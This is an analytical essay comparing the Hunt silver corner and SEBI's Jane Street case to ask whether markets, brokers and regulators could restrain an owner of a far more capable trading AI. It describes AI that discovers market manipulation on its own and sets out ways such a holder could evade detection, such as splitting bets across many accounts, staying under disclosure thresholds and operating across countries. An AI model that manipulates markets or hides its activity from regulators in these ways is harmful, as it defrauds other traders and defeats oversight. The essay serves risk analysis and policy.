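In the summer of 1979, relatives of the late Texas oilman H. L. Hunt began buying large amounts of silver. By the end of the year, they and related companies held more than 195 million ounces, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was about 15% of the estimated world stock. The price of silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August to a peak of more than $50 on 17 January 1980.

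About half of the Hunts' position was in *futures*, contracts to buy silver later at an agreed price. A $30,000 deposit could control more than $170,000 of silver, so the Hunts had to find cash quickly if the price fell.

Brokers should be the first to limit such a customer, because they guarantee its trades to the *clearing house*, which stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure both get paid. But the Hunts used about 20 firms. The brokers in the report knew the family was very rich but not how much silver it held elsewhere, and they didn't insist on finding out.

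A very rich trader can also weaken a check by becoming a part-owner of the firm that is supposed to apply it. The Hunts had bought about 7% of the broker Bache, whose chairman was resisting a hostile takeover, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009). Bache therefore had reasons to favor the family. Its group lent them $233 million against silver, although its brokerage had only about $38 million more capital than the rules required.

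A *position limit*, a cap on how many contracts one trader may hold, would have stopped the Hunts earlier. But according to the CFTC's *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, American metal futures had no such limits when regulators approved them in 1975, and exchanges were reluctant to set any until this crisis. In January 1980 the exchange stopped accepting orders to buy silver unless they closed an existing position, a move that a blogger quoted in Financial Advisor called "almost criminal".

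Fair or not, the rule shows how vulnerable a large trader is to the people who run the market. An exchange can stop a trader from buying more without first proving that the trader broke the law, and it could do the same to the owner of a far more capable AI.

The price then collapsed, reaching $10.80 on 27 March. The Hunts had told their brokers they could no longer pay. They owed about $1.75 billion on their silver, not counting the margin calls on their futures, and the family's oil company had to help them refinance the debt.

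Rules that restrict trading can also hide a problem. For much of March, some silver futures could fall by only $1 a day, while silver for immediate delivery could fall freely. By March 27, the official futures prices averaged $13.26 above the price at which anyone could sell. Brokers valued the Hunts' accounts at the official prices, so accounts that were deep in debt seemed safe. On March 26, Comex, the New York exchange, had cut its required deposits by a third after Bache asked for help.

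The courts took much longer. According to Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, the Hunts blamed the rise in silver on world events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and their lawyers tried to wear down their opponents with delays. Regulators charged the Hunts with manipulation in 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that in August 1988 a jury found they had conspired to corner the market, and ordered them and two other parties to pay more than $130 million to Peru's state silver company.

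The three brothers' wealth delayed the legal checks by years but didn't prevent them. Their combined wealth fell from more than $5 billion in 1980 to about $1 billion in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All That Glitters*, though falling oil prices caused part of that loss. Taxes and court judgments were expected to consume most of what Nelson Bunker Hunt had left.

The Hunts are an imperfect comparison for a sole holder, because they borrowed heavily and bet on one metal. A better trader could avoid both mistakes. Margin calls would then be a much weaker check, and restraining the holder would depend on the remaining checks.

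### Jane Street in India

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India barred Jane Street from the country's securities market and ordered it to hand over $570 million of alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion there in a little over two years.

SEBI alleges that on 21 days Jane Street traded enough shares and futures to influence an index, usually one of bank shares, while holding much larger options bets on that index. Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing conventional arbitrage, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. Its lawyers also say bank shares sometimes moved against its positions.

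The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reports that on one of the 21 days, trading in the bank index's options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 banks' shares, measured in comparable terms. Someone who can move the share prices can easily make more from the options than it costs to move the shares. SEBI, the regulator, calculates that Jane Street made about $86 million from options that day.

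SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024 because of press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret Indian trading strategies. The dispute drew attention to how profitable the strategies were. The firm might have stayed unnoticed for longer if it hadn't sued.

| Step | Hunts | Jane Street |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trading in question | Summer 1979 | 31 August 2023 |
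| Regulator's staff take an interest | October 1979 at the latest | April 2024 |
| First binding limits on the trader | January 1980 | July 2025 |
| First finding by a court or jury | August 1988 | None yet |

SEBI took about eight months to notice trading that it now calls manipulative, and another 15 to restrict it. In those 23 months, a fund that earned 10% a month would have grown about ninefold, and one that doubled every month would have grown more than eight million times. Legal checks alone would be far too slow to contain the faster fund, so the limits that markets place on a trader's growth matter a great deal.

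Having the data didn't settle the question either. Two reviews in 2024, by the National Stock Exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department, reportedly found no evidence that Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its options. The firm believes SEBI then set up a new team because a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates complained, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

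In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street against taking large positions. The firm's lawyer, as reported in Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*, said it stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what counted as large, and resumed when it got no answer. SEBI says the firm defied a clear warning.

SEBI secured the money quickly once it decided to act. Jane Street deposited the full amount, and the trading ban ended on 18 July, two weeks after the order. But the deposit was only about 13% of what the firm had made in India. Its foreign subsidiaries had earned about $3.8 billion there and held about half of that in the country, so SEBI concluded that they had already sent profits abroad.

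As of October 2026, nobody had ruled on whether Jane Street's trading was illegal, and SEBI says its investigation is continuing. On 21 October, an appeals tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must give Jane Street more documents, according to *Jane Street appeal* (Tiwari, 2026).

SEBI's order also makes clear that large profits are not evidence of wrongdoing. A regulator would have no reason to seize anything from a sole holder that simply forecast prices better. But taxes apply to honest profits too. XTX, for example, paid more than £500 million in corporation tax in 2025. Still, an ordinary tax on profits only slows a fortune's growth, and a government could impose a special tax on one trader only if it knew about the trader and was willing to act.

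### Manipulation by AI

Manipulation could be more attractive to a sole holder than forecasting, since it doesn't depend on finding existing pricing errors. But it harms people who may complain, and it is a crime that regulators can punish.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studies how AI might manipulate markets. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, reports that Wellman's team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets. They wanted to learn when it works and what traces it leaves, so that regulators could detect it and exchanges could make their markets less vulnerable. Wellman also worried that an AI with the goal of making money might discover manipulation without its owner asking for it.

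In 2017 he expected an arms race between manipulators and surveillance systems, and said that American regulators were "really outgunned" in technology, though a remark that old is weak evidence about their tools today. More recently, in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, he called "supercharged manipulation" likely, because people who already manipulate markets will use the best tools they can get.

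### Could a regulator with weaker AI notice?

A regulator can order brokers to reveal who owns an account, compare accounts that no rival can see, and demand an explanation. With these powers, it could notice a suspicious record without understanding the trader's strategy or forecasting prices as well as the trader does.

Suppose a trader's expected gain over a year is five times the typical effect of luck. By the same calculation as for the trading contests, the expected gain reaches twice the typical effect of luck after about two months. A trader good enough to get rich fast therefore soon has a record that is hard to put down to chance.

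But suppose the same trader divides a large number of unrelated bets equally between 100 accounts. In each account, the expected gain over a year is now only half the typical effect of luck, and it takes 16 years for the expected gain to reach twice the typical effect of luck over the same period. Each account looks ordinary, even though the total profit is extraordinary. The regulator has to know that the accounts have the same owner to notice that total, and a more intelligent AI can't work out who owns them if the records don't contain enough evidence.

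The Hunts' brokers had this problem too. They could have seen the danger from a list of what the family held at the other firms, without better analysts.

Proving manipulation is harder than noticing a profit because the regulator has to show what the trades were for. SEBI and its own surveillance staff disagreed about the purpose of trades even at a human-run firm, and the owner of a far more capable AI might not know why it placed an order. United Nations University's *The Market Can No Longer Govern Itself* (2026) notes that the law usually treats AI as a tool and holds the organisation that uses it responsible, but that this becomes harder as systems act more independently. It also warns that regulators work over years while the technology changes within months.

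### How the checks could fail

A sole holder would be hardest to stop if it made modest profits in many places and never needed to borrow. Rules on disclosing large holdings typically apply to a stake in one company, so they could miss a trader with small stakes in thousands of companies. In India, for example, foreign funds have to reveal their owners to the securities regulator, SEBI, only if they meet certain criteria, and the public sees much less. In October 2026 India's Supreme Court declined to order full public disclosure, according to Legal 500's *AIF And FPI Disclosures* (2026).

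Exchanges also miss breaches of clear rules, even when no superhuman intelligence is involved. An Indian broker told a tribunal that a client's position in natural gas options had allegedly reached 27%, against a limit of 2%, and that the exchange had never sent an alert. The tribunal cancelled the exchange's fine on the broker because the order was signed by someone who had already left the exchange's committee, according to Business Standard's *SAT sets aside ₹1.49 crore MCX penalty on Ventura over invalid order*.

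Operating in several countries makes enforcement harder. Jane Street traded in India through companies based in Singapore, Hong Kong and Mumbai, with senior managers elsewhere. SEBI could see the trading on Indian exchanges, but it feared the money would be out of reach by the time it finished investigating. A holder that took a little from each of 50 countries might not seem important enough for any of them to pursue.

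The most serious case is one in which the sole holder is a state. It could exempt its trading from its own taxes and disclosure rules, order its regulators not to investigate, and imprison people who revealed the secret. It would already have things that are hard to buy, including an army and some claim to legitimate authority. A private developer might get similar protection if its government relied on the developer's AI for defence and wanted the developer to get richer.

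Other governments could still freeze a state's money abroad, as Western countries did with Russian central bank reserves in 2022. But they would first have to discover what the state was doing, and might hesitate to provoke a country with much better AI. In this scenario, trading profits would add to power the state already had.

### What wide access does to the checks

Competition from other traders would reduce the profits available to buy influence, and the remaining profits would go to many owners with different interests. A regulator would also find it easier to act against one of a hundred firms than against a company whose AI the whole economy relied on.

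With wide access, every firm would have more capable competitors watching it. A rival with similar AI could recognise a strategy that people had missed and would have a reason to report it, as a hedge fund apparently did with Jane Street. Some complaints would be attempts to get rid of a competitor, so regulators would still have to check them. Brokers could use the AI to estimate what they would lose if a customer failed, but only if they knew about the customer's positions at other firms.

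Wide access would make some checks harder to apply. A position limit covers each trader separately, so it wouldn't stop a hundred funds whose AIs gave them the same advice from all building the same dangerous position. Exchanges might need to halt trading more often if those funds all tried to sell at once. More people would have a capable tool for manipulating prices, though their targets would also be better equipped.

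Regulators would benefit most directly from having the AI. They could use it to search records for accounts that seemed to have a common owner, or to test whether a pattern of orders made sense without manipulation. They would still need the legal right to collect those records and staff who could act on the results. But regulators could get this benefit without wide access. A government that learned of a sole holder could require the holder to give regulators its best model, although they would depend on the holder not to substitute a weaker one.
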